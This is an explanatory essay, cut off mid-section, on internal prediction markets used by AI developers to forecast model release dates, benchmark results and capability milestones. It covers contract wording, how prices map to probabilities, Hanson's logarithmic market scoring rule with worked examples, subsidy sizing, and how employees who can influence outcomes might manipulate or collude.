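# Internal prediction markets as forecasts of AI capabilities and deployment dates

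## How an internal prediction market works and what an AI developer would ask it

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay 1 dollar, or 1 point of play money, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. People read a contract's price as the probability of the event. An internal prediction market is open only to the staff of one organisation, unlike public markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi (real money) or Manifold (play money). Employees often know things about a project that never appear in status reports, and trading gives them a reason to reveal what they know.

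The first company prediction market was probably one that the economist Robin Hanson helped create at Project Xanadu, a hypertext venture. His Overcoming Bias post *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* describes 18 people betting on cold fusion through a paper market-maker on the common-room wall. In May 1990 the market switched to whether Xanadu would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died. The new contract opened at around 70%, and Deng died first. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a report for a lending company considering its own market, names Google, Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Siemens and Ford among the many firms that have since tried the idea. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had launched an internal market by 2024, according to *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwarz, 2024).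 AI developers have published very little about how well such markets forecast their own models, and most of the evidence from companies concerns sales and project deadlines.

### One contract, from wording to payout

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a new model at the end of June. The organiser of its internal market offers this contract: "Model X is available through the public API by 30 June." (An API is the interface through which outside programmers use a model.) The contract trades at 0.70.

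An engineer who has seen the latest test results thinks the model has a 0.85 chance of coming out on time, so she buys a claim for 0.70 that pays 1 if it does. She makes 0.30 if the model is on time and loses her 0.70 if it is late. A colleague who puts the chance at 0.50 takes the other side, paying 0.30 for a claim that pays 1 if the model is late. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so when word of a failed safety test spreads, the price falls before anyone has revised the official schedule. At the deadline, the organiser decides whether the event happened, under rules written in advance, and the winners collect their payouts. This decision is called the resolution.

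The engineer needs somebody to trade with, and in a small company there may be nobody. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of the trade. The organiser has to cover the program's losses, and the subsidy is the amount the organiser is prepared to lose to traders in exchange for their information. Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves far, and a thin market has little of it.

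A single contract gives only the probability of release by one deadline, so a market on a release date usually lists contracts for several deadlines. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes this approach for election results. If the contract for release by 30 June trades at 0.70, the one for 31 July at 0.85 and the one for 30 September at 0.95, traders collectively put the chance of a release in July at 15%, in August or September at 10%, and later or never at 5%.

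Many markets use play money and offer prizes to give it value. NewsFutures, an early commercial site, let traders redeem virtual currency for monthly prizes such as a television, and Google's first market had a leaderboard and $10,000 in awards each quarter. Siemens and Hewlett-Packard ran early internal markets with real money. Each had only 20 to 60 traders, and the firms gave them a starting portfolio or matched their deposits because it was hard to get employees to trade.

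Public markets can be far larger than internal ones, but some are smaller than many internal markets. Fortune (2026) reported that traders staked more than $47.3 million on a single Kalshi contract about the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. A Polymarket contract on Anthropic's next top-tier model had 28 traders and about $1,000 of volume when Struct, a site that tracks such markets, recorded it. Internal and public markets differ more consistently in what their traders know. Staff have inside information, which is confidential knowledge from their work. An internal market exists to collect this information, whereas an employee who trades on it in a public market may be breaking the employer's rules or the law.

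### Why people read the price as a probability

In the textbook argument, a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't is worth 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, where p is the event's probability. At any other price, traders can make an expected profit by buying or selling, and their trades move the price towards p.

This works if everyone agrees on p, but traders in a real market don't. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, examined what the price means when they disagree. He assumed that traders care only about expected winnings, that each bets a whole fixed budget, and that budgets are unrelated to beliefs. Under those assumptions, the price equals the share of traders who think it is too low. A price of 0.70 therefore shows little more than that 70% of traders put the chance above 0.70. The average belief is about 0.49 if those traders are barely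 above 0.70 and the other 30% think the event impossible, but about 0.91 if the 70% are nearly certain and the rest are just below 0.70. In general, for a price of p, the average belief lies between p² and 2p − p².

But people rarely bet everything they have on a small edge. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of more cautious traders, for whom each extra dollar matters less the richer they are (logarithmic utility). Such a trader, with wealth y and belief q, buys y(q − p) / p(1 − p) contracts at price p, and sells if that number is negative. If three traders have 100 points each and beliefs of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, then at a price of 0.70 the first wants to sell about 95 contracts, the third wants to buy about 95, and the second does nothing, so supply equals demand at the average belief. If the third trader has 200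 points instead, the price rises to 0.75, because wealthier traders count for more. That may be an advantage if they became wealthy by being right.

If traders have other attitudes to risk, the price differs from their average belief, but typically by no more than a percentage point when disagreement is moderate, and by very little for prices between 0.20 and 0.80. The gap is larger near 0 and 1 and when beliefs vary widely. A price of 0.70 can therefore reasonably be read as an average belief of about 70%, while a price of 0.03 needs more care. Even a price that matches the average belief will be wrong if the whole staff has the same mistaken idea of how training is going.

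### Four questions and how they go wrong

A market price is hard to interpret when the contract doesn't clearly define the event. After the 2026 Super Bowl, traders disputed whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at halftime, since she danced on stage but did not audibly sing. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket resolved its contract to "Yes", which paid a dollar. Kalshi invoked a rule for ambiguous cases and settled at the last traded price, which was 26 cents for "Yes". Questions about AI could easily lead to similar disputes.

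A developer could ask about its own release date with a claim that seems precise, such as "Model X is available through the public API by 30 June." Different people at the company know different parts of the answer. The training team knows whether the model is finished, the safety testers know what is still failing, the infrastructure staff know whether there are enough chips to serve it, and a few executives know whether they would hold it back even if it were ready.

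It is harder to define when a model counts as available. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was going to "a limited set of organizations", with paying ChatGPT users and the API to follow over the coming days (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The outcome of a contract that expired that night would have depended on whether a limited rollout counts. Anthropic took about two months to go from limited to general release. Claude Mythos Preview had strictly limited distribution from early April 2026, and Claude Fable 5, a version for general use, arrived only in June (*Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Polymarket usually counts an open beta or an open waitlist as available, but not a closed beta.

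Model names cause as much difficulty. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, a successor to GPT-4 under another name would count, but an update such as GPT-4.5 would not. Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?*, mirrored on Mantic, was stricter and would count a model with a different name only if OpenAI made clear that it was the expected one. Polymarket's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?*, copied on Orrery, would count a GPT-5.7 but not a GPT-6. *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?*, also on Orrery, required the model to be named Claude 5 or be a recognised successor to Claude 4. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, which could be argued either way. The organiser of an internal market can easily avoid this problem by referring to the model by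 its project code.

"Released by 30 June" and "available on 30 June" are different contracts, because a model can be withdrawn after its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Polymarket traders were soon betting on when it would be restored to American customers, under rules that Struct reproduced. A better wording for Model X would be: "Any paying customer can use the model from project P through the public API at some time before midnight UTC on 30 June; a limited preview does not count, and later withdrawal does not matter."

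A developer could ask about **a benchmark result**, such as whether "Model X is first on the Chatbot Arena text leaderboard, with style control on, at noon Eastern Time on 30 June." Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and style control adjusts for length and formatting. Polymarket ran one contract with style control off, *Which company has best AI model end of November?*, listed on Accrue, and a matching one with it on, *Which company has top AI model end of November? (Style Control On)*. Both used the same leaderboard at the same minute and broke ties by alphabetical order of company name. The rules for Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* also cover what happens if the leaderboard is offline at the time of the check or permanently unavailable.

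Questions about test scores can also become ambiguous if the test changes. The forecasting site Metaculus, on its page *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), listed a question on whether an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, before 2026. If the maintainers of such a test replace faulty problems halfway through the year, scores from January and December are not directly comparable. The contract therefore has to specify the test's version and settings. It also has to specify who runs the test, since developers often report their own scores. Within the firm, the evaluation team knows the most, but once it has run the test, its trades reveal an existing result instead of forecasting one.

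In a market on a capability milestone, the event is something a system can do, such as "By 31 December, an agent built on Model X completes at least 8 of 10 tasks on a sealed list, each of which took one of our engineers a full day, with no human help after the first instruction." The people to ask are the researchers who train the agents and the engineers who use them daily. Traders are likely to dispute what counts as help, whether one success in five attempts is enough, and who marks the work. Sealing the list in advance stops people from choosing tasks that suit the model. A question about a technical quantity that anyone can check is easy to settle but reveals little about what the model can do. For example, a contest at Google included "How many parameters will the next LaMDA model have?", referring to the company's language model at the time.

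**A deployment target in an ordinary firm.** Most companies that use AI don't build it, and their questions are about claims such as "The AI agent closes at least 40% of the customer support tickets opened in June, with no human reply, according to the ticketing system's report of 7 July." Support staff see which tickets the agent gets wrong, the engineers connecting it to customer records know what is broken, and the finance department may know that the budget is about to change. Disputes will be about how to count tickets that customers reopen, replies that a person approved with one click, and spam removed from the total. If management cares more about the exact share than about whether it reaches 40%, an index contract is a better fit. It pays in proportion to the result, so a price of 0.34 means that traders expect, on average, a share of 34%.

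### Scoring the forecasts

A prediction market is well calibrated if about 70% of the events it prices at 70% happen, and likewise for other prices. Checking calibration takes many resolved contracts. A market can be well calibrated and still be useless. If a company meets 60% of its deadlines, a market that prices every deadline at 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which ones the company will miss.

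The Brier score takes account of both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer has three targets and meets only the first. Its official plan, taken at face value, gave all three a probability of 1. The market prices and average staff poll answers are invented for the example.

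| Target | Outcome | Official plan | Market | Staff poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X in the public API by 30 June | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Model X first on the leaderboard on 30 June | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Agent closes 40% of June's tickets | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Brier score | | 0.667 | 0.297 | 0.262 |

The market's sum is (0.70 − 1)² + (0.40 − 0)² + (0.80 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.89, and a third of that is 0.297. This is much better than the plan's score but worse than the poll's, and also worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.50 every time. But if the agent had closed a few more tickets and met the third target, the market would have scored 0.097 and the poll 0.162, so three questions are too few to settle which method is better.

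### Four tests for a company market

An AI developer would first check whether the market's prices are accurate, using calibration and Brier scores over a decent number of questions. It would then check whether they are more accurate than the official schedule or a simple staff poll, both of which it could have without a market. The poll is the stronger alternative. Manski suggested measuring expectations directly, with rewards for accuracy if necessary, and a survey can also reach people who would never trade and show how much respondents disagree.

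Third, does anyone act on the price? A market that changes no decisions will normally have negligible impact, however accurate it is, as Yagudin and colleagues argued. Suppose the developer has booked a launch event for 30 June. Moving it now costs $200,000, and cancelling at the last minute costs $1 million. At a price of 0.95, the expected loss from keeping the date is $50,000, so the planners keep it. At 0.70, the expected loss is $300,000, so they should move the event, saving $100,000 on average if the price is right. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 would not change their decision, because moving the event is the better choice only when the price is below 0.80.

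The fourth test is whether those savings exceed the costs and risks. Staff spend time trading and writing questions, and the organiser pays for prizes or a subsidy. The price of a contract on an unannounced model is confidential and can leak. Another risk is price manipulation, which is trading to move the price away from what the trader believes. A project lead might do this to make a late project look on schedule. Outcome manipulation, which is changing the event itself to win a bet on it, can do more damage. For example, a support manager who holds the 40% contract can win it by letting the agent close tickets it has not solved.

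## How prices form when few people trade

In the example of Model X, an engineer who puts the chance of an on-time release at 0.85 wants to bet against a colleague who puts it at 0.50. Because she works on the model, her eagerness suggests that she knows something he doesn't. If he takes this seriously, he should raise his estimate, and he may then no longer want the bet. She should also wonder why he is willing to bet against her. In a market of a few dozen well-informed people, such doubts can stop trade altogether.

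### Why colleagues may refuse to bet

Milgrom and Stokey proved the no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). It assumes that traders don't enjoy risk, that they have already made any trades they want for other reasons (such as insurance), and that they agree on how to interpret each piece of information. It also assumes that everyone's acceptance of the trade is common knowledge, meaning that each trader knows that the others accept, knows that they know it, and so on. Under these conditions, private information never leads to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading.

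Their example can be retold as a bet on Model X. The project is in one of five states, and an engineer and a safety tester can each rule out some of them.

| State | Chance of this state and an on-time release | Chance of this state and a late release | What the engineer knows | What the tester knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
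| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The tester would pay the engineer a dollar if the model is on time, and the engineer would pay the tester a dollar if it is late. Suppose the project is in state 3. The engineer knows only that it is in state 3 or 4, where an on-time release is twice as likely as a late one, so she puts her chance of winning at two-thirds. The tester knows only that it is in state 2 or 3, where a late release is twice as likely as an on-time one, so he also puts his chance of winning at two-thirds. They will bet if neither considers the other's reasons for betting.

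But in state 1 the tester would know the state and refuse, because the model would be on time 80% of the time. So if the engineer sees "1 or 2" and the tester accepts, it must be state 2, where she loses three times out of four. She should therefore refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, the tester should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5". State 3 is then the only one in which both would accept. The odds there are even, so neither expects to gain, and any dislike of risk is enough to stop the bet.

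Reaching this point takes several rounds of reasoning. An engineer who asks only whether a naive tester would accept the bet in states 3 and 4 concludes that the tester would accept in both. The engineer therefore learns nothing from the tester's acceptance, and bets.

People do bet with each other, despite the no-trade theorem. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, acknowledged that real markets have surprisingly high levels of speculation, and suggested that people may be irrational or may bet to show off their expertise. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, argues that the theorem doesn't explain how prices form because it assumes every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. Colleagues may also disagree about what a failed test means, which breaks another of the theorem's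 conditions. The theorem therefore poorly predicts how much people in a real office will trade, but it does show that a market without a subsidy depends on people betting for fun or misjudging why others want to bet.

Traders in small markets can also struggle to find a partner. When an employee posts an offer, the only person who accepts it may be someone who has just heard some news. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, point out that posting an offer in a thin market reveals information with little chance of any benefit. The offers that do appear can also be unrepresentative. Hassoun notes in a thesis on prediction markets that moderate beliefs often don't show up in a thin order book (the list of open offers to buy and sell).

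Hanson describes the worst case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they don't. Nobody will bet against her, so an ordinary market can't reflect what she knows. This could easily happen at an AI developer if only one engineer has seen the latest training run.

### How a subsidy produces a price

An automated market maker trades with anyone at the price its formula gives, so a trader learns nothing about the project when it accepts her bet. If the organiser is prepared to lose money through the market maker, the traders as a group can make a profit. Chen and Pennock explain that this gets around the no-trade theorem.

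Hanson's formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, grew out of a way of paying individual forecasters. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's reward rises with the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and she maximises her expected reward by reporting her true belief. But several forecasters will usually give the organiser different answers. Hanson solved this by having a single current forecast that anyone can change. Whoever changes it receives the reward for the new forecast and pays the reward for the one it replaced.

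In practice, traders see this as a market in two kinds of claim, "yes" and "no", each paying 1 point if it turns out to be right. Let q_yes and q_no be the numbers of each that traders have bought. The market maker keeps track of a cost function:

C = b ln(exp(q_yes/b) + exp(q_no/b))

Here exp is the exponential function, ln is the natural logarithm, and b is a number the organiser chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of a "yes" claim is the rate at which C rises as traders buy more of them:

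p = exp(q_yes/b) / (exp(q_yes/b) + exp(q_no/b))

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. The price is 0.50 and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. An engineer who puts the chance of an on-time release at 80% needs to buy about 138.6 "yes" claims to bring the price to 0.80. C is then 100 ln 5, or 160.9, so she pays 91.6 points. If the model is released on time, her claims pay 138.6 points and she gains 47.0. If it is late, she loses the 91.6 points she paid.

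Her expected profit is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3 points. It would be 16.7 if she stopped at 0.70 and 14.8 if she went on to 0.90, so she does best by moving the price exactly to her belief. This assumes that she doesn't mind risk and isn't planning to trade again. A cautious engineer would stop earlier, and one who expects to trade later may not move the price all the way yet.

If a safety tester then moves the price from 0.80 down to 0.60, he loses 28.8 points if the model is on time and gains 69.3 if it is late. Across both trades, the organiser loses 18.2 points if the model is on time and makes 22.3 if it is late. The result would have been the same if one person had moved the price straight from 0.50 to 0.60. Hanson (2007) showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that, for either outcome, the organiser's gain or loss depends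 only on the opening and final prices, however many people trade.

If the market opens at 50%, the organiser can lose at most b ln 2, or 69.3 points here, which happens if traders push the price to the correct answer. Opening further from 50% raises the possible loss if the less likely outcome happens. For example, if the market opens at 10% and the event happens, the loss can reach b ln 10, or 230 points. But if the organiser believes the chance is 10%, opening there instead of at 50% lowers the highest expected loss from 69.3 points to 32.5, because the event is unlikely and traders earn much less if it doesn't happen.

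### Choosing the size of the subsidy

A larger b makes the price harder to move and raises the organiser's possible loss. The table shows what happens when an employee spends 500 points on "yes" from an opening price of 50%.

| b | Price after she spends 500 points | Her profit if the event happens | Organiser's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.7% | 69 | 69 |
| 300 | 90.6% | 178 | 208 |
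| 1,000 | 69.7% | 332 | 693 |

With b = 100, one overconfident person can push the price almost to certainty, although she would risk 500 points to win 69. With b = 1,000, the price is much more stable, but an employee who is 90% sure would need about 1,609 points to move it there. If she has only 500, the price will stop near 70% unless others join her.

Berg and Proebsting (2009), in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, describe using the rule in many markets at Microsoft and call the choice of b "a vexing problem". They found that prices swung wildly if b was too low, and that traders became frustrated by static prices if it was too high. They estimated how many people would trade, then chose b so that the price would reach a fixed level, such as 99%, if all of those people put all their currency on the same outcome.

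For 30 employees with 100 points each, this gives a b of about 767. If only five of them trade, they can't push the price above 74%, even if all five are certain and spend all their points. Turnout is hard to predict in a new market, so Berg and Proebsting also began adjusting b as more currency came in. They often saw a burst of trading when a market opened or a reminder went out, and little in between. A price in a small market may therefore be weeks out of date, so it is worth publishing the date of the last trade with the price.

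Prizes also affect the price. If only the top few traders win something, a trader in fourth place may do best by making a wild bet she doesn't believe in. Berg and Proebsting instead turned market currency into raffle tickets, so that each extra unit gave the same extra chance of winning. Traders were frustrated when people with small balances won, so the organisers sometimes offered a large raffle prize and a smaller one for the top trader.

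More liquidity doesn't always make prices more accurate. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) studied short-term contracts on financial and sporting events at the exchange TradeSports. The prices of more liquid contracts were no closer to the outcomes and were sometimes further away, possibly because people who leave offers standing unwittingly bet against better-informed traders, and their offers slow the price's response to news. An automated market maker with a very large b could have a similar effect, since it keeps offering nearly the old price after news breaks. A larger subsidy also pays more to anyone who can change the outcome. Chakraborty and Das (2014) modelled this danger in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*.

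Chen and Pennock proved that for a given maximum loss, no market maker can offer more liquidity than another at all prices. Hanson's rule offers more when the price is near 50%, while an alternative they designed does better near 0% and 100%. Moallemi and Robinson (2024), in *pm-AMM*, show that how much a contract's price tends to move also depends on its current level and the time left. Hanson's rule with a fixed b doesn't adjust for time, so at a given price it provides the same liquidity whether a contract has a day or six months to run. Most trading in crypto-based prediction markets now goes through order books, but a company with 30 traders can't easily use one because too few people would be posting offers.

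Public markets are trying to attract professional firms to do this job. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, argues that such firms could improve prices on average while slower traders still get bad terms just after news arrives. His results come from simulated data he built to test his methods, so they aren't evidence about live markets. But the concern also applies to a small internal market. When a safety test fails, the first person to hear about it can collect most of the subsidy, and a colleague with a more careful analysis may have nothing left to earn.

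### From deadlines to a release date

Suppose contracts for the release of Model X by the end of January, February and March trade at 0.15, 0.40 and 0.70. Subtracting each price from the next gives a 15% chance of release in January, 25% in February and 30% in March, which leaves 30% for later or never. The median is the date by which the chance of release reaches 50%. The chance is 40% by the end of February, so reaching 50% takes 10 of March's 30 percentage points. If release is equally likely on every day in March, that takes a third of the month, which puts the median at about 10 March. You can't calculate an average date, because the last 30% has no date attached.

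The prices also show how the forecast should change if a month passes without a release. If there is no release in January and traders learn nothing else, the remaining possibilities add up to 85%. The February contract should then fall from 0.40 to 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29, and the March contract from 0.70 to about 0.65. If the March contract stays at 0.70, either traders have learned something that makes a release by March more likely, or they haven't been paying attention.

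In a thin market, the prices of related contracts can contradict each other until somebody notices. If release by the end of February trades at 0.40 and release by the end of March trades at 0.38, the prices imply a negative chance of release in March. A trader can buy "no" on February for 0.60 and "yes" on March for 0.38, paying 0.98 in total for a guaranteed return of at least 1.

The organiser can prevent this by running one market over four outcomes: January, February, March, and later or never. Hanson's rule extends to more outcomes, and its prices always add up to 1. If N outcomes start out equally likely, the maximum loss is b ln N. For b = 100, this is 139 points for the four outcomes, compared with 208 for three separate contracts that each open at 50%.

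Carnegie Mellon University ran a much more detailed version to predict when its new computer science buildings would open. *The Gates Hillman prediction market* (Othman and Sandholm, 2013) describes how traders could bet on any span of days. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated market-making in the large* (2010), reports that 169 active traders placed almost 40,000 bets over nearly a year, with 365 possible opening days. The market reacted to official news about the opening and also anticipated that news. Othman's thesis, *Automated Market Making*, reports that the market predicted the date correctly. This is encouraging for forecasting release dates, but the evidence comes from one building project, and the people who judged the market a success had also designed it.

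Othman and Sandholm also explain why a whole distribution can be more useful than a single date. Suppose Model X will come out in February if it passes its safety tests, and in June if it has to go back for more training. An average forecast of April would be a date nobody expects, and a marketing team that planned for it would be either two months late or two months early.

But dividing the same period into shorter intervals raises the market maker's maximum loss. With b = 100, that loss is 248 points for twelve months and 590 for 365 days. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes running linked markets at different levels of detail, with less liquidity in the finer ones, so that the total loss stays below a fixed limit however narrow the intervals become. For most release dates, weekly or monthly contracts are probably enough.

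### Questions that take years to settle

Forecasts of AI capabilities often concern events several years away, which are harder to price. Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening within three years, and a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A contract that pays 1 dollar in three years is worth only 0.95/1.05³, or about 0.82, today. Above that price she would rather put her money elsewhere, even though 0.82 is well below the true probability. By the same calculation, an event with a 5% chance could stay priced as high as 0.18 because no one would find it worthwhile to bet against it.

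Page and Clemen (2013) studied a large set of transaction prices and found that they were reasonably well calibrated close to the deadline. For distant events, prices were too low when the event was likely and too high when it was unlikely. Only traders willing to wait for a fairly low return could have profited from these errors. This bias is a problem for questions about dangerous capabilities, where the difference between 3% and 15% could matter a lot.

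A subsidy helps only if it compensates traders enough for tying up their stake until the market resolves. The engineer who moved the price from 0.50 to 0.80 expected to make 19.3 points on a stake of 91.6. Over three years at 5%, she would give up about 14.4 points of interest on that stake, leaving an expected gain of around 5.

Play money has a similar problem, even though it has no interest rate. Points tied up in a 2030 contract can't be used on next month's questions, and a prize at the end of the quarter gives traders no reason to wait. Employees may also leave before the contract settles. The organiser could add interest to points held in long contracts, or replace a distant question with nearer ones, such as whether an agent will complete a certain set of tasks by December. The nearer questions will attract more trade, but somebody still has to judge what they imply about 2030.

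### When everyone knows the same thing

A market is most useful when people hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and three employees each have independent evidence that alone would raise their estimate to 70%. The first moves the price to 0.70. The second can infer the first's evidence from the price, adds his own, and moves it to about 0.84. The third does the same and moves it to about 0.93. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all three together raise them from even to about 12.7 to 1.

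If all three have read the same status report, the right answer is still 70%. The first trader moves the price there and the other two have nothing to add, so the organiser has paid for a forecast that any one of them could have given. If the second and third don't realise that the first relied on the same report, they will count it again and push the price too high, to 93%. Laboratory experiments can test how well small groups avoid this mistake, and a company can reduce the risk by recording who has seen which results.

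An error that the whole staff shares is harder to correct, because the subsidy rewards only traders who can improve on the current price, and nobody expects to profit by betting against the error. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), writing about elections, note that the biases of traders with opposing preferences tend to partly cancel out, though there is no clear reason why the result should be unbiased. Supporters of both candidates bet on an election, but at an AI developer almost everyone may be hoping for the same on-time release. Past winners gain influence as their balances grow, but this corrects a shared error only if some of them didn't share it. Adding traders from the same team would increase trading without bringing in anyone who disagrees, so the organiser would do better to invite people from other teams who have seen different evidence.

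## Traders who can change the outcome or fear for their careers

An engineer working on an AI model knows more about its release date than almost anyone, partly because she can change it. If she bets on a delay and it happens, an internal market pays her the same amount whether she predicted the delay or caused it. She may also decide not to bet against the planned date because she knows her manager has promised it to the board.

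### What an engineer could earn from a delay

Suppose the contract "Model X ships by 30 June" trades at 0.80 on an automated market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule. An engineer who can cause a delay starts buying "no" at 0.20. If her purchases raise the price of "no" to r and the model is late, her profit is b ln(r/0.20), where b determines how hard the price is to move. The most she can win is b ln(1/0.20), or about 1.61b, which is 161 points when b is 100. She can get most of this by pushing "yes" down to 0.05, which costs her 277 points and pays 433 if the model is late, a profit of 156.

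If the organiser provides a larger subsidy by raising b from 100 to 1,000, no single trader can swing the price, but a saboteur's maximum profit rises from 161 points to 1,609. If the market opened at 0.50 with b at 100, the organiser loses at most 69 of the 161 points, and colleagues who bought "yes" on the way up to 0.80 lose the other 92. The reward for sabotage also grows as traders become more confident of "yes", and at a price of 0.95 it is b ln 20, or about 3b.

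Let v be the dollar value of a point to her, and c the dollar value she puts on the harm to herself from causing a delay, including any lost bonus, the risk of dismissal and a guilty conscience. If she can guarantee the delay, she gains from sabotage when 1.61bv is greater than c. With b at 100 and points worth a dollar each, she would be risking her job for $161. At $100 a point she could make about $16,000, which might tempt some people. Her calculation doesn't include the company's loss. In the earlier example, cancelling the launch event at the last minute would cost $1 million, however little she wins.

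Most engineers can make a delay more likely but can't guarantee one. If an engineer can raise the chance of a delay from 20% to 50%, her best trade moves the price to 0.50 and her expected profit is only about 22 points. But the temptation to cause a delay grows once she has placed a bet. An engineer who honestly expected a delay and bought those 433 claims has already paid for them, so a delay is now worth 433 points to her. She might be slow to fix a bug she would otherwise have fixed that evening.

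A limit on how much each person can spend changes the calculation:

| b | Spending limit | Lowest price of "yes" she can reach | Her maximum profit if the model is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | close to 0 | 161 |
| 100 | 50 points | 0.49 | 95 |
| 1,000 | none | close to 0 | 1,609 |
| 1,000 | 50 points | 0.76 | 178 |

At odds of 4 to 1, nobody can make more than 200 points from a stake of 50, however large b is. The organiser can therefore use a large b to keep the price steady without creating a large reward for sabotage. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that an honest engineer who is sure of a delay can only bring the price down to 0.76. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) makes the same objection to trade limits in general.

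### When several traders can affect the result

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market on whether a project meets its deadline. Traders start with different opinions, so some bet on success and others against it, and they dislike risk, which keeps their bets small. Each trader can raise or lower the odds of success at a personal cost that rises steeply with the size of the change. The model also assumes that traders ignore the effect of their own trades on the price and have no stake in the project besides the bet.

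Under these assumptions, everyone who holds "yes" works for success and everyone who holds "no" works against it. Much of this effort cancels out, but if two traders are equally cautious, the one whose estimate is closer to 50% pushes harder. Suppose the optimist's estimate is 90% and the pessimist's is 60%, which puts the price at about 0.79. A push that improves the odds by a ninth raises the optimist's estimate from 90% to only 90.9%, while an equal push the other way lowers the pessimist's from 60% to 57.4%. The pessimist has more reason to push because his effort changes his estimate more, so on balance the market makes the launch slightly less likely. When the price is below 50%, the net push is towards success. The push isn't strong enough in either case to move the price to the other side of 50%.

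A company might welcome part of this effect, since staff who have bet on a launch have another reason to work hard. Ottaviani and Sørensen's assumption that employees ignore their own effect on the price is also doubtful, and they themselves call it "perhaps unrealistic".

Chakraborty and Das drop that assumption in *Trading On A Rigged Game* and let traders respond to each other. In their model, adapted here to a release, Alice and Bob are each responsible for half the work, and each privately knows whether they can finish their half on time. Alice trades first, and Bob may trade after her. Each then decides whether to deliver, though Bob acts honestly if he hasn't traded. The contract pays 1 if both deliver, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.

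If the market opens at 0.50 under the logarithmic rule and Bob is likely to trade, Alice moves the price to either 0.20 or 0.80 and stops. At 0.20, Bob earns as much by letting the release fail as by delivering his half and moving the price back to 0.50. At any lower price, he would earn more by delivering. Because Alice stops at 0.20, he pushes the price to 0, and neither of them delivers. Without having to discuss it, they take the organiser's whole subsidy, 68% of which goes to Alice. When b is 100, she gets 47 points and he gets 22.

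If Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market, Alice has to predict what he will honestly do, and her price becomes a real forecast. In the two numerical examples that Chakraborty and Das plot, the chance of his staying out has to reach 83% and 96% before this happens. Collusion also can't be detected from the market's accuracy record. The final price matches the outcome exactly, so the market would get a perfect Brier score for a failure that its payouts had encouraged.

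This model leaves out any reason to do good work apart from the bet. Di and colleagues include one in a model where two employees choose each week whether to work hard, which brings a personal gain or loss, and trade under a quadratic scoring rule. If that gain or loss lies within a certain range, both employees work exactly as they would have without the market and report honestly. When hard work and slacking are equally attractive, they may report dishonestly. Similarly, the engineer gains from sabotage only if the prize exceeds her personal loss. A real release also depends on many people who never trade, so each trader controls less of the result. I would therefore worry most about contracts on small tasks that one or two people control.

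### Rewards that never favour a delay

A company could also change the rewards so that nobody gains from a failure. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls such schemes "principal-aligned", where the principal is the company.

A bonus for an on-time launch can remove a forecaster's incentive to delay it without distorting her forecast. Suppose a forecaster who gives an on-time launch a probability p is paid under a quadratic rule, with 2p − p² points if the launch is on time and 1 − p² if it is late. She expects the most points when she reports her true belief, but if she reports 0.20, she gets 0.36 points for an on-time launch and 0.96 for a late one, so she would prefer a delay. Now add a bonus of 1 point for an on-time launch. The bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, so she still reports honestly, but she now prefers an on-time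 launch because it gives her 1.36 points instead of 0.96.

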